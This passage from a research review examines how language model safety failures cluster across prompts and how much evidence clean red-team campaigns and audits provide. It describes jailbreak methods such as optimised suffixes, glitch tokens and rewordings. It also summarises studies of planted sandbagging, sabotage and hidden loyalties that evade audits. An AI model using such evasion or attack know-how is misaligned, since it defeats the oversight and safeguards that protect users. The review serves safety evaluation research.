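The simplest measure of distance between two prompts is edit distance, counted here in characters. Embedding distance compares embeddings, which are lists of several hundred numbers that a separate model computes from the prompts. Researchers often report it as cosine similarity, which is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The third option is sameness of meaning, which makes two prompts neighbours if a person or another model judges them to be requests for the same thing.

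*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives a harmless pair of prompts that differ by one space. The model described an icon library when the prompt mentioned "fort awesome", but a fort-building game when it mentioned "fortawesome". A reader who knows the library would take the two names to mean the same thing, so the prompts are close in both edit distance and meaning, yet they get unrelated answers. However, the model reads tokens rather than characters, and "fortawesome" is a single token, while "fort awesome" consists of other tokens. If distance counts the tokens that differ, the two names have nothing in common, and the change in behaviour is less surprising. Embedding distance could be small or large, depending on which model computes the embeddings.

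Researchers often use embeddings to check that a rewording has kept its meaning. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) generated rewordings of 2,000 harmless prompts and required each to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.60 to the original. That allows an angle of up to 53 degrees between the two embeddings, so a rewording can pass even if its meaning has changed somewhat.

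People also misjudge which prompts are equivalent. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) tested whether models abandon an answer when the user objects to it. Models did so 0.9% of the time with one wording of the objection, but appeared to do so 25 to 30% of the time with three others that were meant to be equivalent. Those three did not ask the models to reconsider, and the models responded to the objection itself. For example, when told that their friends disagreed, they replied that they had no friends. Such replies accounted for 50 to 99% of the apparent abandonments, depending on the model. The behaviour looked jagged largely because the prompts differed in meaning in a way their writers had missed.

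Rewording a request can change how often it is refused. In *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026), requests to recommend a doctor or nursing home were never refused when they asked for a list, but were refused 64 to 84% of the time when they asked for advice or mentioned trust. The effect of rewording also varies between models. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) reworded a claim that the user was a lawyer and sent 200 requests with each version. The number of refusals differed by one for Llama but rose from 34 to 57 for Apertus.

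A refusal rate alone does not measure this unevenness. Anonto and colleagues found that Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refused almost the same share of their harmless prompts, 4.65% and 4.66%. For each refused prompt, they took the five most similar accepted prompts and scored how differently the model processed them from the refused one. The score was high for 40.88% of Mistral's refusals and 0.40% of Qwen's. They conclude that Mistral's refusals are much less consistent. But the score can't be used to tell whether refusals cluster, because it uses only accepted neighbours. A refused prompt surrounded by other refusals could score the same as one surrounded by accepted prompts.

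### Failure maps of two models

The most direct evidence that failures form regions comes from a 625-cell grid by Munshi and colleagues. They had GPT-5-Mini rate prompts for indirectness and claimed authority, and used the two ratings to place each prompt on the grid.

The search saved one prompt per cell. At each step it altered a saved prompt and sent the new version to the model under test. Two judge models scored the answer for ten kinds of harm, and the highest score became the prompt's score. The new prompt replaced the one already in the cell if it scored higher. A cell counted as failing if its saved prompt scored above 0.5.

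After 15,000 queries to each model, 370 of the 394 filled cells for Llama-3-8B (94%) were failing, and Munshi and colleagues describe the whole map as a single failing region. For GPT-OSS-20B, 146 of 227 filled cells (64%) were failing, with safe cells mixed among them. They take these maps as evidence that failures form regions.

### Whether scattered failures could produce the same maps

The maps are weaker evidence than they look, because each cell shows only the worst prompt found there. The search made about 38 queries for every filled Llama cell. Suppose that failures were scattered at random, and that each prompt had a 7% chance of failing whatever its neighbours did. The chance of at least one failure in 38 prompts would then be

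1 − 0.93³⁸ ≈ 0.94,

which is the share of failing cells on the map. For GPT-OSS-20B, with about 66 queries per filled cell, a failure rate of 1.5% would make about 63% of cells fail. These figures assume that prompts are independent and evenly spread over the cells, which is a simplification because the search builds new prompts from old ones. Still, the Llama result is compatible with a solid region where almost every prompt fails and with a scatter where 93% of prompts are safe.

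The maps also depend on the search. With the same number of queries on GPT-OSS-20B, PAIR, another automated search, filled 395 cells and found failures in 73 of them (18%). PAIR therefore found no failure in at least 73 of the cells that failed in the first search. The same search can also give different maps. In three shorter runs on Mistral Large 3, the number of failing cells averaged 146, with a standard deviation of 77. A cell that appears safe next to a failing one may be one where the search has not yet succeeded.

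Keeping each cell's worst score also magnifies judging errors. With 38 prompts per cell, wrongly scoring 5% of safe answers above 0.5 would make 86% of cells fail even if every answer were safe. Errors that common seem unlikely, since the same judges scored no cell above 0.5 for GPT-5-Mini, although its answers may have been easier to judge. But the number of failing cells does depend on the scoring method, falling from 370 to 288 for Llama and from 146 to 103 for GPT-OSS-20B when a toxicity classifier replaced the harm score.

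The grid also has no axis for topic. Two adjacent failing cells may hold one prompt about malware and another about medical advice, in which case their closeness on the grid is weak evidence about whether either prompt would still cause a failure after a small change.

The rating method may have created some of the pattern. The Llama map has narrow bands of low scores at authority ratings of about 0.35, 0.55 and 0.80, and Munshi and colleagues suggest that such bands mark thresholds at which models recognise authority. But if GPT-5-Mini tended to rate prompts in multiples of 0.05, few prompts would land in the rows from 0.36 to 0.40, 0.56 to 0.60 and 0.76 to 0.80, because each row falls between consecutive multiples. These rows would then look safer than the rest because they were tested less.

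The GPT-OSS-20B map is better evidence of structure because it has enough safe cells to show a pattern. Failures were concentrated among direct requests that claimed little or moderate authority, and among requests that claimed the most authority. If failures were scattered at a uniform rate, these concentrations would appear only if some parts of the grid had been searched much more heavily than others. This is possible, since much of the area for indirect requests was left unexplored. At most, the map supports the existence of broad areas where failures are more common, with many safe prompts inside them.

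### Attack strings that break when a few characters change

The best-known evidence for isolated failures dates from 2023, when researchers made chatbots answer harmful requests by adding computer-optimised strings of nonsense. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) randomly altered some characters in strings that had worked on Vicuna and Llama 2, two open models. Nearly every level of alteration at least halved the success rate, and some kinds of change reduced it to below 1% when applied to 10% of the characters.

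Measured by edit distance, these failures form tiny regions rather than single points. Robey and colleagues use a simplified model in which an attack still works if fewer than k characters differ from the original string, and fails otherwise. For a string of 100 characters from an alphabet of 100 symbols, with k set to 10, about 10³⁰ of the 10²⁰⁰ possible strings would work, so a random string would succeed with a probability of about 1 in 10¹⁷⁰. A broad search would not hit such a region by chance, but an optimiser that can follow the model's scores may still reach it.

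The result is different if the distance between prompts is measured by their meaning. The added string means nothing, so the prompt makes the same request with or without it, yet the model answers one version and refuses the other. A failure and a refusal would therefore be at the same point.

Most failures may be less fragile than these. The optimiser's objective did not favour strings that survive small changes, and both models are now old. People also get past refusals by rewording their requests in ordinary sentences, which usually still work after a typing error.

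### Odd tokens

Some single tokens also produce strange behaviour. Tang and colleagues tested every token in the vocabularies of ten open models by asking each model to repeat it, spell it and count its characters. Depending on the model, 11.9 to 19.5% of tokens caused an error in at least one task. Some of those errors may only reflect how badly language models count characters. On repetition, the simplest task, the models failed on 7 to 10% of tokens.

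Most such errors are harmless, but odd tokens can weaken refusals. Tang and colleagues inserted them into 1,000 harmful requests per model, and 23.4% of the requests drew unsafe answers. They then gave the models the same text but, where they had found a suitable split, divided each odd token into smaller tokens that the model handled normally. The unsafe share fell to 6.1%, even though the edit distance between the two versions was zero. Ordinary users cannot choose how a model splits their text, but the result confirms that similarity in characters is a poor guide to which inputs the model treats as similar.

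Language models store an embedding for every token, and odd tokens that look isolated in text can have embeddings that lie close together. *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) describes GlitchHunter, a detection method that builds a graph of token embeddings and looks for clusters of likely odd tokens. A tester with access to the weights could therefore search a region for tokens that would look scattered to a tester who sees only text.

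Even the second tester can find single odd tokens by trying them all, because the largest vocabulary in the study had only 262,144 entries.

### Harmful answers beneath a safe opening

A prompt's possible answers also have neighbours, because an answer that starts with a refusal could have started with a different token. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation*, examined these alternatives for 100 harmful requests and three open models. They made each model start its answer with each of the 100 most likely first tokens, generated 100 completions from each start, and used a judge model to label the results.

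For some requests, the most likely first token produced no harmful answer in its 100 completions. At least one of the other 99 first tokens led to a harmful answer at least half the time for 53.1% of these requests in Gemma 3, 68.1% in Gemma 4 and 34.5% in Qwen 3.8.

The models rarely produce those openings. For Gemma 4, the average rate of harmful answers to the plain requests was 14% when all 100 openings counted equally, but 3.5% when they were weighted by probability. The hidden failures are close to the usual answer because one different token leads to them, but that token is usually improbable. Repeating a request makes that token more likely to appear at least once.

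Zhou and Wang also measured how much of this neighbourhood fails when a prompt is under attack. They applied nine known attacks to each request and took the strongest. With that attack, an average of 93% of the 100 openings led to harmful answers at least half the time in Gemma 3, compared with 88% in Gemma 4 and 40% in Qwen 3.8. Failures filled most of the neighbourhood in the Gemma models, whereas Qwen had many safe openings among the harmful ones. The judge was a Qwen 3.8 model, so the difference between the families needs confirmation from another judge.

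An attack can preserve a request but change which answers are likely, so a tester cannot assume that the openings that are dangerous for the plain request are the same ones that matter under attack. In Gemma 4, when the most likely opening under attack was high-risk, it was absent from the plain request's 100 most likely openings in 75.6% of cases.

### Stable and sensitive attacks

In *JailBound*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for neighbouring failures in the embeddings of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, where inputs can vary continuously. They searched for strong attacks whose effect was locally stable and for sensitive attacks whose effect changed greatly with small adjustments. They then moved each attack a set distance in four fixed directions and checked whether a judge model changed its verdict on the answer.

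For the strong attacks, 7 to 18% of these moves changed the verdict, and the share did not rise steadily as the distance grew 128-fold. For the sensitive attacks, the share was 14 to 21% at the smallest distance and 39 to 46% at the largest. Some attacks therefore appear to be well inside a region of consistent behaviour, and others near an edge.

Many of the unchanged verdicts may have been refusals rather than failures, though, because only about half of the strong attacks succeeded in a related test on similar prompts. Four directions are also very few in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a deliberately chosen move might still change the verdict, as it did with image classifiers.

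Most points in this space don't correspond to any text that someone could type. When Wu and colleagues replaced each optimised embedding with the nearest real token, the average success rate fell from 37.1% to 30.3%. The score for one satirical prompt about social status fell from 0.85 to zero on the judge's scale of unsafe answers. A region of embeddings that cause failures may therefore contain few real prompts, which would make it hard to find by testing text.

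### Which failures look like regions

Failures triggered by a prompt's meaning are the most likely to form regions when distance is measured by meaning. Examples include the misaligned answers to questions about fishing and the Joe Biden backdoor that mentions of other presidents also trigger. A broad search over topics and styles has a reasonable chance of finding such failures. Optimised strings occupy tiny regions under edit distance and have no useful neighbours in meaning. Odd tokens are isolated under both measures but may cluster in the model's embeddings. Ordinary rewordings that get past refusals are probably red-teamers' most common concern, but the evidence does not yet show whether they form solid regions or areas with a raised but modest failure rate.

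A fairly small experiment could settle this for the Llama map. Researchers would write 20 new prompts for each of the 394 filled cells without seeing how the model answers them, and count every failure instead of keeping only the worst. A typical cell would have one or two failures if failures are scattered at a rate of 7%, and nearly 20 if the cells belong to a solid region. The test would take 7,880 queries, about half as many as the original search. On GPT-OSS-20B, researchers could use the same counts to check whether cells with high failure rates are next to one another more often than chance would predict.

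Researchers could compare distance measures by starting from known failing prompts and writing variants at increasing distances under each measure, such as 1, 3 and 10 changed characters, or cosine similarities of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.75. For distance in meaning, several people would first have to agree that the rewordings make the same request. Researchers would need to sample many answers to each prompt to tell real changes in failure probability from random variation. If failures form regions under a given measure, the failure rate will stay high over the first steps and then fall towards the rate for unrelated prompts of the same kind. If they are isolated, it will drop to that rate at the first step.

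Some of the starting failures should come from user reports or targeted searches, because broad searches mostly find large regions. A tester planning a broad search should then spread the tests out using the distance measure on which the failure rate falls most slowly, since each test covers the most untested prompts around it that way.

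## How likely the search was to find a failure that exists

Even a search that spreads its tests well can miss a failure, so how strongly a clean result supports safety depends on how often the search finds a failure when one exists. The rule of three cannot give this rate for an adversarial search, whose chance of success depends on the red-teamer's skill, time and tools, and on the kind of failure.

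### What one clean campaign is worth

Kaur weighs an adversarial search by two elicitation rates, q₁ and q₀. The search finds a failure in an unsafe model with probability q₁ and in an acceptable model with probability q₀. The rate q₀ is rarely zero, because an acceptable model can have a few minor failures and a judge can mistake a safe answer for a harmful one.

A clean result has probability 1 − q₁ if the model is unsafe and 1 − q₀ if it is acceptable. By Bayes' rule, it multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by

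(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

Suppose a campaign finds a failure in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it finds none, the odds that the model is unsafe are multiplied by 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. If the odds were even beforehand, the probability that the model is unsafe falls from 50% to 10%. Kaur expresses this shift in bits, where each bit halves the odds, so a factor of nine is 3.17 bits. A benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to shift the odds by the same factor toward a failure rate of 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000.

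If the same campaign also finds a failure in 85% of acceptable models, a clean result multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by 0.1/0.15, or two thirds. The probability that it is unsafe falls only from 50% to 40%, and the result provides 0.58 bits of evidence. This could happen if the judge counts borderline answers as failures, so that a determined expert nearly always finds one.

| q₁ | q₀ | Factor by which one clean campaign reduces the odds | Bits | Independent clean campaigns needed for a hundredfold reduction |
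|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 3.17 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.85 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 1.5 | 0.58 | 12 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | No number is enough |

These rates are illustrative, not measured. They show why a clean result can be uninformative even when the attack success rate, the figure red-teamers usually report, is high. A search that breaks half of unsafe models and few acceptable ones is more informative than one that breaks nearly everything. An attack success rate also depends on the attacker's goals and resources and on the judge, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, so a q₁ measured under one set of conditions may not hold under another.

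Both rates apply to a whole campaign, so an expert's 100 adaptive prompts still count as one trial. Counting every prompt as a separate trial with the same rates would turn 3.17 bits into 317, or odds of about 10⁹⁵ to 1 from a single expert's work.

Kaur counts another trial only when someone starts again with a different operator or random seed and carries nothing over. If a campaign comes back clean with probability 0.9 for a safe model and 0.1 for an unsafe one, five independent clean campaigns would reduce the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of about 59,000. But starting again does not guarantee independence. If 10% of unsafe models fail only in long conversations and every team sends single prompts, all five campaigns will miss those models, and five clean results will reduce the odds no more than one would.

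### Testability in ordinary software

Software engineers have studied a similar problem, using the term testability. In *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, Bertolino and Strigini (1996) define testability as the probability that one test, on an input from a stated distribution, exposes a problem in a program that has a fault. This probability depends partly on who or what judges the tests, because a judge may overlook a wrong output or notice an error in the program's memory that never reaches the output.

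If testability is h, a search of T independent tests has q₁ = 1 − (1 − h)ᵀ. If the judge raises no false alarms, q₀ is zero, because there is nothing to find in a fault-free program.

Bertolino and Strigini imagine 10,000 programs, of which 200 are perfect, and tests that have a 95% chance (q₁) of exposing a faulty program. All 200 perfect programs pass, but so do about 490 of the 9,800 faulty ones. Passing raises the odds that a program is perfect twentyfold, but only 29% of the programs that pass are perfect, because so few were perfect to begin with.

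Other researchers had advised developers to write programs in which faults cause failures more readily, so that tests would expose them. Bertolino and Strigini showed that this can make a program less trustworthy after it passes its tests, because any remaining fault also causes more failures in use. The expected failure rate is the probability that a fault remains times h, the failure rate if one does. The table applies their formula to a program that had a 10% chance of being fault-free before testing and then passed 1,000 tests resembling real use.

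| Testability (h) | Chance that a fault remains | Expected failure rate in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 89% | 1 in 11,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77% | 1 in 1,300 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.04% | 1 in 257,000 |

Raising testability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 multiplies the expected failure rate by more than eight, because 37% of faulty programs still pass. Testability has to rise much further before the expected failure rate falls. Bertolino and Strigini therefore recommend using better judges and observing the program's internal state more closely, which expose faults without making failures more frequent. A red team can likewise raise q₁ by using a more sensitive judge or examining the model's internal activity.

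They also expected testability to fall as developers fix faults, because the easiest faults to find are fixed first. If a developer patches whatever a red team finds and the team repeats the same search, the search's q₁ is probably lower on the patched model.

### Searches for planted behaviour

Measuring q₁ requires a positive control, a model known to have the bad behaviour. Kaur writes that AI laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their searches succeed on them. Several research groups published such results in 2025 and 2026, after training a behaviour into a model and having auditors look for it.

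In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as constant flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They trained the models not to confess. An auditing agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat access and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, which used another model to write many varied texts for the target to continue. Averaged across all the tools, the success rate ranged from 22.2% to 51.3%, depending on how the researchers had trained the target.

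If q₀ were zero, a failed search would provide 1.25 bits of evidence against a failure at a success rate of 58.0%, but only 0.36 bits at 22.2%. These rates come only from models with planted behaviour, so they can't be used to estimate q₀. The agent also had to make ten guesses even if it had found nothing suspicious, so no run ended in a clean result in the usual sense.

Success rates differed widely between behaviours, which the averages don't show. On one type of model, the agent identified a hidden scepticism about AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat access and in 15 of 16 with either of two better tools.

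Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, also tested for false alarms. A red team trained two models to sandbag, or hide their abilities during a test, and gave three honest models odd habits meant to arouse suspicion. With 160 person-hours available, the auditors caught one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagged all three honest models. If those were the true rates, a clean result would suggest sandbagging, because only sandbaggers would get one. In a later phase, the auditors could also train the models. They caught the sandbagger they had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly. Taylor and colleagues caution that they had too few models to estimate rates.

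Anthropic's auditors did better in an easier case. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work but not to conceal it. A researcher working with an automated agent had two hours to distinguish them from two benign versions, and classified all five correctly. The agent alone exposed only one saboteur. It found clear evidence against the other two but lost it when summarising thousands of transcripts.

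In these results, q₁ is 100% and q₀ is zero. If those were the true rates, a clean audit would rule out an overt saboteur. But the results come from only three saboteurs and two benign models, so the separate 95% limits are 37% or more for q₁ and 78% or less for q₀. If both rates were at those limits, a clean audit would multiply the odds of sabotage by 2.8.

Narrow behaviours can escape an audit. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to encourage extreme acts that favoured a particular politician, but only when the user already held extreme views that would benefit that politician. Under those conditions, the models did so about 70% of the time. Auditors using five standard prompting techniques, with 30 answers each, exposed the loyalty only when they knew which politician it favoured; knowing what kind of user triggered it was not enough.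 The techniques also found nothing in models without this training. A clean audit by auditors who don't know the politician is therefore almost no evidence that the loyalty is absent.

Once the auditors knew who the politician was, the most successful technique exposed the loyalty in 17% of one model's answers, so a campaign of 30 such answers would very probably expose it at least once. For that model, knowing the politician's identity turned a nearly useless search into a useful one.

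Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) also found that prompting did not separate models with a planted behaviour from controls (*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*). Across ten prompting attacks on five models of each kind, the behaviour appeared at indistinguishable rates in both groups. They then trained a small part of each model on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour. Models that already had the behaviour learned to show it more readily than the controls did, which separated the two groups. An auditor using this method must still guess which behaviour to look for, and Kane and colleagues have not compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

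Developers also use the term "elicitation rate" for results on the model under test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives such a rate from 320 automated audits per model, with some invalid audits excluded, and cautions that low rates need careful interpretation. To interpret one, a reader would need to know the rate the same audits produce on a model that has the behaviour.

### Whether planted behaviour resembles natural failures

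A success rate on planted behaviour is a good estimate of q₁ only if natural failures are about as hard to find as planted ones. Bertolino and Strigini doubted this for large programs, because testers estimated testability by inserting simple errors, while the faults left in mature software are often subtle, such as a mismatch between two modules. They found inserted errors a more believable guide for small procedures.

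Planted behaviour in language models may be easier to find than natural failures. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports, from a study of 33 models with planted behaviour, that training on a narrow subject leaves recognisable traces in a model's internal activity. Auditors who see only text cannot read those traces, but the training can also show in what the model writes. One behaviour planted in AuditBench models was to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. When the auditing agent had these models write the user's side of a conversation, the models invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

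Planted behaviour can also be harder to find than an accidental failure, because someone has tried to hide it. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess, and Taylor and colleagues' red team designed its models to defeat the auditors. A model that decided for itself to sandbag might also reveal this in its written reasoning, which the planted sandbaggers did not need to produce.

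*How to train your model organism* (2026) recommends checking that the internal activity and written reasoning of a model with a planted failure look natural. It also cites evidence that interpretability results on these models depend strongly on how they were trained. A q₁ estimated on models trained with one method is therefore weak evidence about failures that arose in another way.

Known natural failures may make better controls. Kane and colleagues used two. Gemma 3 27B expresses apparent distress after several turns of conversation, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claims to have run code that it has no means of running. The Qwen behaviour did not appear on their own test prompts, though other researchers had found it with a large automated search. A red team could run its usual search on models like these and count how many known failures it finds. The resulting q₁ would probably still be too high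 for undiscovered failures, because somebody has already managed to find the known ones.

### Defences that passed their developers' tests

Later attacks on published defences provide evidence from outside the laboratory game. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-examined nine defences for image classifiers from papers at a leading machine-learning conference. They broke six completely and one partially, under the conditions the original papers had set.

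In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 recent language model defences. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. In 2026, Munshi and colleagues placed three types of defence in front of Llama-3-8B, and their search still reached the maximum harm score against each.

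Researchers rarely publish a defence that fails their own tests, so these counts do not give q₁. They are closer to the 29% in the software example, which is the share of sound programs among those with a clean result. For the nine image defences, that share was at most two ninths. KataGo fits the same pattern, since a second adversary beat it after its developers' rivals had failed with the first.

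### A clean result for GPT-5-Mini

Munshi and colleagues' grid search found failures in Llama-3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B but none in GPT-5-Mini. With 15,000 queries, it filled 72% of the grid's cells for GPT-5-Mini, more than for either other model, but no answer scored above the failure threshold of 0.5. Random prompting and two other automated attacks, PAIR and TAP, also found no failures with 15,000 queries each. Munshi and colleagues conclude that GPT-5-Mini is strongly robust.

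The rule of three could bound the failure rate only for random prompting, at about 1 in 5,000 prompts from the same generator. The strength of the evidence from the other searches depends on their elicitation rates. The grid search found failures in all seven other models that Munshi and colleagues tested, in five of them with only 3,000 queries. If those seven were a random sample of breakable models, q₁ would be at least 65% with 95% confidence. With q₀ at zero, the clean result would then reduce the odds that GPT-5-Mini is similarly breakable by a factor of at least 2.9. For models as weak as Llama-3-8B, on which even random prompting reached the maximum score, q₁ is presumably much higher. The result is therefore good evidence that GPT-5-Mini resists these single-prompt attacks far better than Llama-3-8B does.

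But the seven models are not proper positive controls, because the evidence that they are breakable comes largely from the same searches and judges. If the grid search had missed every failure in one of them, that model would have looked robust, and the miss would not have been counted. The study also includes no model known to be acceptable, so it gives no estimate of q₀.

Every method peaked at exactly 0.50 on GPT-5-Mini, and so did the one method that found no failures in GPT-OSS-20B. The study's settings give equal weight to the judges' votes and their probabilities. If the score is the average of the two, an answer that both judges vote safe can't score above 0.5, however high the probabilities are. In that case, the 0.50 peaks may come from the scoring formula, and GPT-5-Mini's average of 0.47 would not mean that it nearly failed.

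Some features of the search may have made it less likely to find failures in GPT-5-Mini than in other models. GPT-5-Mini rewrote the prompts for every attack in the grid search, including the attack on itself. Its prompts worked against other models, but it may be poor at writing harmful requests that it would answer itself. Munshi and colleagues also limited answers to 500 tokens. If that limit included the hidden reasoning that GPT-5-Mini produces before answering, it could have cut some answers short.

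The search used only single prompts. Munshi and colleagues also acknowledge that people still need to check the judges. To measure q₁ properly, researchers could run the same search on a version of GPT-5-Mini with a known failure and have people read a sample of the answers. They would need to do this separately for each kind of failure. For a failure that appears only over several turns of conversation, q₁ is probably close to zero, so the 15,000 clean queries would barely change the odds that it exists.

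## Estimating failure rates too low to observe

Because each tenfold reduction in the upper bound takes ten times as many random prompts, several research groups have tried to estimate very low failure rates in other ways. Besides recording whether each answer was a failure, they measure things like how probable a harmful answer was or how close a safe answer came to being harmful. Instead of more samples, each method relies on the assumption that some regularity connects the failures that can be observed to those that can't.

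### Projecting from the worst prompts in a test

Most of the risk in a large deployment often comes from the few prompts with the highest failure probabilities. Jones and colleagues forecast how high these probabilities will be among many more prompts than they tested. They use extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in large samples.

They first convert each prompt's failure probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. They then assume that at the top of the range, the share of prompts S(ψ) with scores above ψ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

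ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, with a negative.

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. The worst of n prompts should be near the level that only one prompt in n exceeds. Setting S to 1/n and converting back to probabilities gives

−ln Q(n) = C · n⁻ᵏ,

where Q(n) is the forecast failure probability of the worst of n prompts, and C and k come from the fitted line.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has a failure probability above 1 in 10,000, and the worst has a probability of 1 in 1,000. As n rises from 100 to 1,000, −ln Q falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it keeps falling by a quarter with each tenfold increase in n, the worst prompt will fail 0.6% of the time in a deployment of 10,000 prompts, 2% in one of 100,000 and 5% in one of a million. Sampling one answer to each of the 1,000 test prompts would very probably have found no failures.

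Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each one, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts asking how to make it. In most experiments, they calculated the probability that a Claude model from 2024 would produce a specific harmful sentence, because this takes a single pass through the model. They used the probabilities for 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts.

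The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), so some of the others must have been very far off. About a third of all the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% when Jones and colleagues instead fitted a standard curve to all the test prompts. The two methods differed more on a related quantity, the share of prompts whose failure probability exceeds a set threshold. The ten-prompt method was typically wrong by a factor of 6 or 7 and the standard curve by a factor of 2,000 or more, evidently because average prompts are a poor guide to the worst ones.

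A smaller experiment used at least 100 complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts. Forecasts of whether any prompt would fail more than half the time were correct in 75% of cases. This is closer to what a developer wants to know, but it took at least a million answers.

The method assumes that the worst prompts in deployment continue the trend of the worst prompts in the test. A trigger, such as a password that always causes a failure, can break that trend. If 1 prompt in 100,000 contains the password, a test of 1,000 prompts will miss it 99% of the time. The forecast for a million prompts in the example would then still be 5%, although about ten of those prompts would contain the password and cause failures. A fit to ten prompts can also change considerably by chance from one test set to another.

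### Repeated attempts and false alarms

A similar problem arises when a tester wants to know what share of harmful requests a model would still refuse after thousands of attempts. After N attempts, that share is the average of (1 − p)ᴺ over all requests, where p is a request's chance of success per attempt.

Extrapolating this average can give very inaccurate predictions. Suppose half the requests succeed on 10% of attempts and half succeed on 0.1%. About 55% of requests will have no success after 20 attempts, and 45% will have none after 100. The curve flattens only because most of the easy requests have already succeeded. A power law through those two points predicts that 26% will have no success after 10,000 attempts, but the true figure is 0.002%.

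*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) found that a power law with a fixed exponent also failed on real models. It instead assumed that the logarithms of the requests' success probabilities follow a bell curve. Using up to 100 varied attempts per request on two small open models, this method predicted the share of requests with no success after up to 10,000 attempts with a typical error of about 23%, while an earlier statistical model was off by a factor of 1.7 to 2. The bell curve is again an assumption about requests too hard to succeed in the smaller test.

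The judge can distort such estimates more than the choice of curve. In Biroli's data, one automated judge labeled 4.4% of answers harmful, while another labeled 0.3% of the same answers harmful. People who checked a sample agreed with 14% of the first judge's harmful labels and 79% of the second's. They also found harm in about 3% of the answers they checked that both judges had labeled harmless. If those answers were typical, the judges missed more harmful answers than they caught.

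The judge's false alarms accumulate as a tester repeats a request, so a model that never fails will eventually appear to fail. Extrapolation cannot measure a failure rate well below the judge's false-alarm rate unless the tester corrects for the false alarms.

### Making failures common, then correcting for it

Importance sampling draws answers from an altered model that fails often, then corrects for the alteration. Let p(y) be the probability that the original model gives the answer y, and q(y) the probability that the altered model gives it. The original failure rate is the sum of p(y) over all harmful answers, and multiplying and dividing by q(y) leaves it unchanged:

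failure rate = Σ p(y) = Σ q(y) · [p(y)/q(y)].

The tester can therefore sample from the altered model, give each harmful answer a weight of p(y)/q(y) and each safe answer a weight of zero, and take the average. If the original model gives a certain harmful answer 1 time in a million and the altered model gives it half the time, 1,000 altered answers will include about 500 harmful ones:

weight of each harmful answer = 0.000001 / 0.5 = 0.000002
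estimated failure rate = 500 × 0.000002 / 1,000 = 0.000001

Direct sampling would need about 3 million answers for a 95% chance of seeing that answer once.

The correction works only if the altered model also produces the other harmful answers that the original model gives. Suppose the original model gives a second harmful answer 10 times in a million, but the altered model gives it only once in a million. The true failure rate is then 11 in a million. In 999 out of 1,000 such tests, the second answer never appears and the estimate is 1 in a million, 11 times too low. In the remaining test, it appears once with a weight of 10, and the estimate jumps to about 1%, roughly 900 times too high. The average over many repetitions is correct, but a tester usually runs the procedure once.

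Long answers make this harder, because an answer's weight is the product of its tokens' weights. If the original model gives each token of a 200-token answer a probability 10% higher than the altered model does, the answer's weight is 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 190 million.

### Results on events with known rates

In 2025, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested such methods on language models with one, two or four layers. These models are small enough to run on more than 4 billion random inputs, so the true rates are known fairly well. The rare event was a chosen token becoming the model's top prediction for the next token. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the test on tokens with rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion.

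Two of Wu and Hilton's methods used importance sampling to search for inputs that produce a given token. For the rarest tokens, the search often found no such inputs, so the estimated rate was exactly zero. Wu and Hilton compensated for this with an adjustment fitted to the true rates, which a tester would not normally know.

Their third method records n of the model's internal states and splits each into a part that points towards the target token and a remainder. It then pairs every such part with every remainder to make n² artificial states. The method assumes that the two parts vary independently, which is only approximately true, and it overestimated the rates, especially the lowest ones. For a safety test, overestimating may still be better than estimating zero.

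In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) create the altered model by adjusting the original's weights to make a stand-in for the failure more likely, with a penalty that keeps the altered model close to the original. For an agent that might gain extra permissions and delete data, the stand-in could be issuing a delete command. The stand-in may include harmless cases but must not leave out important ways of failing.

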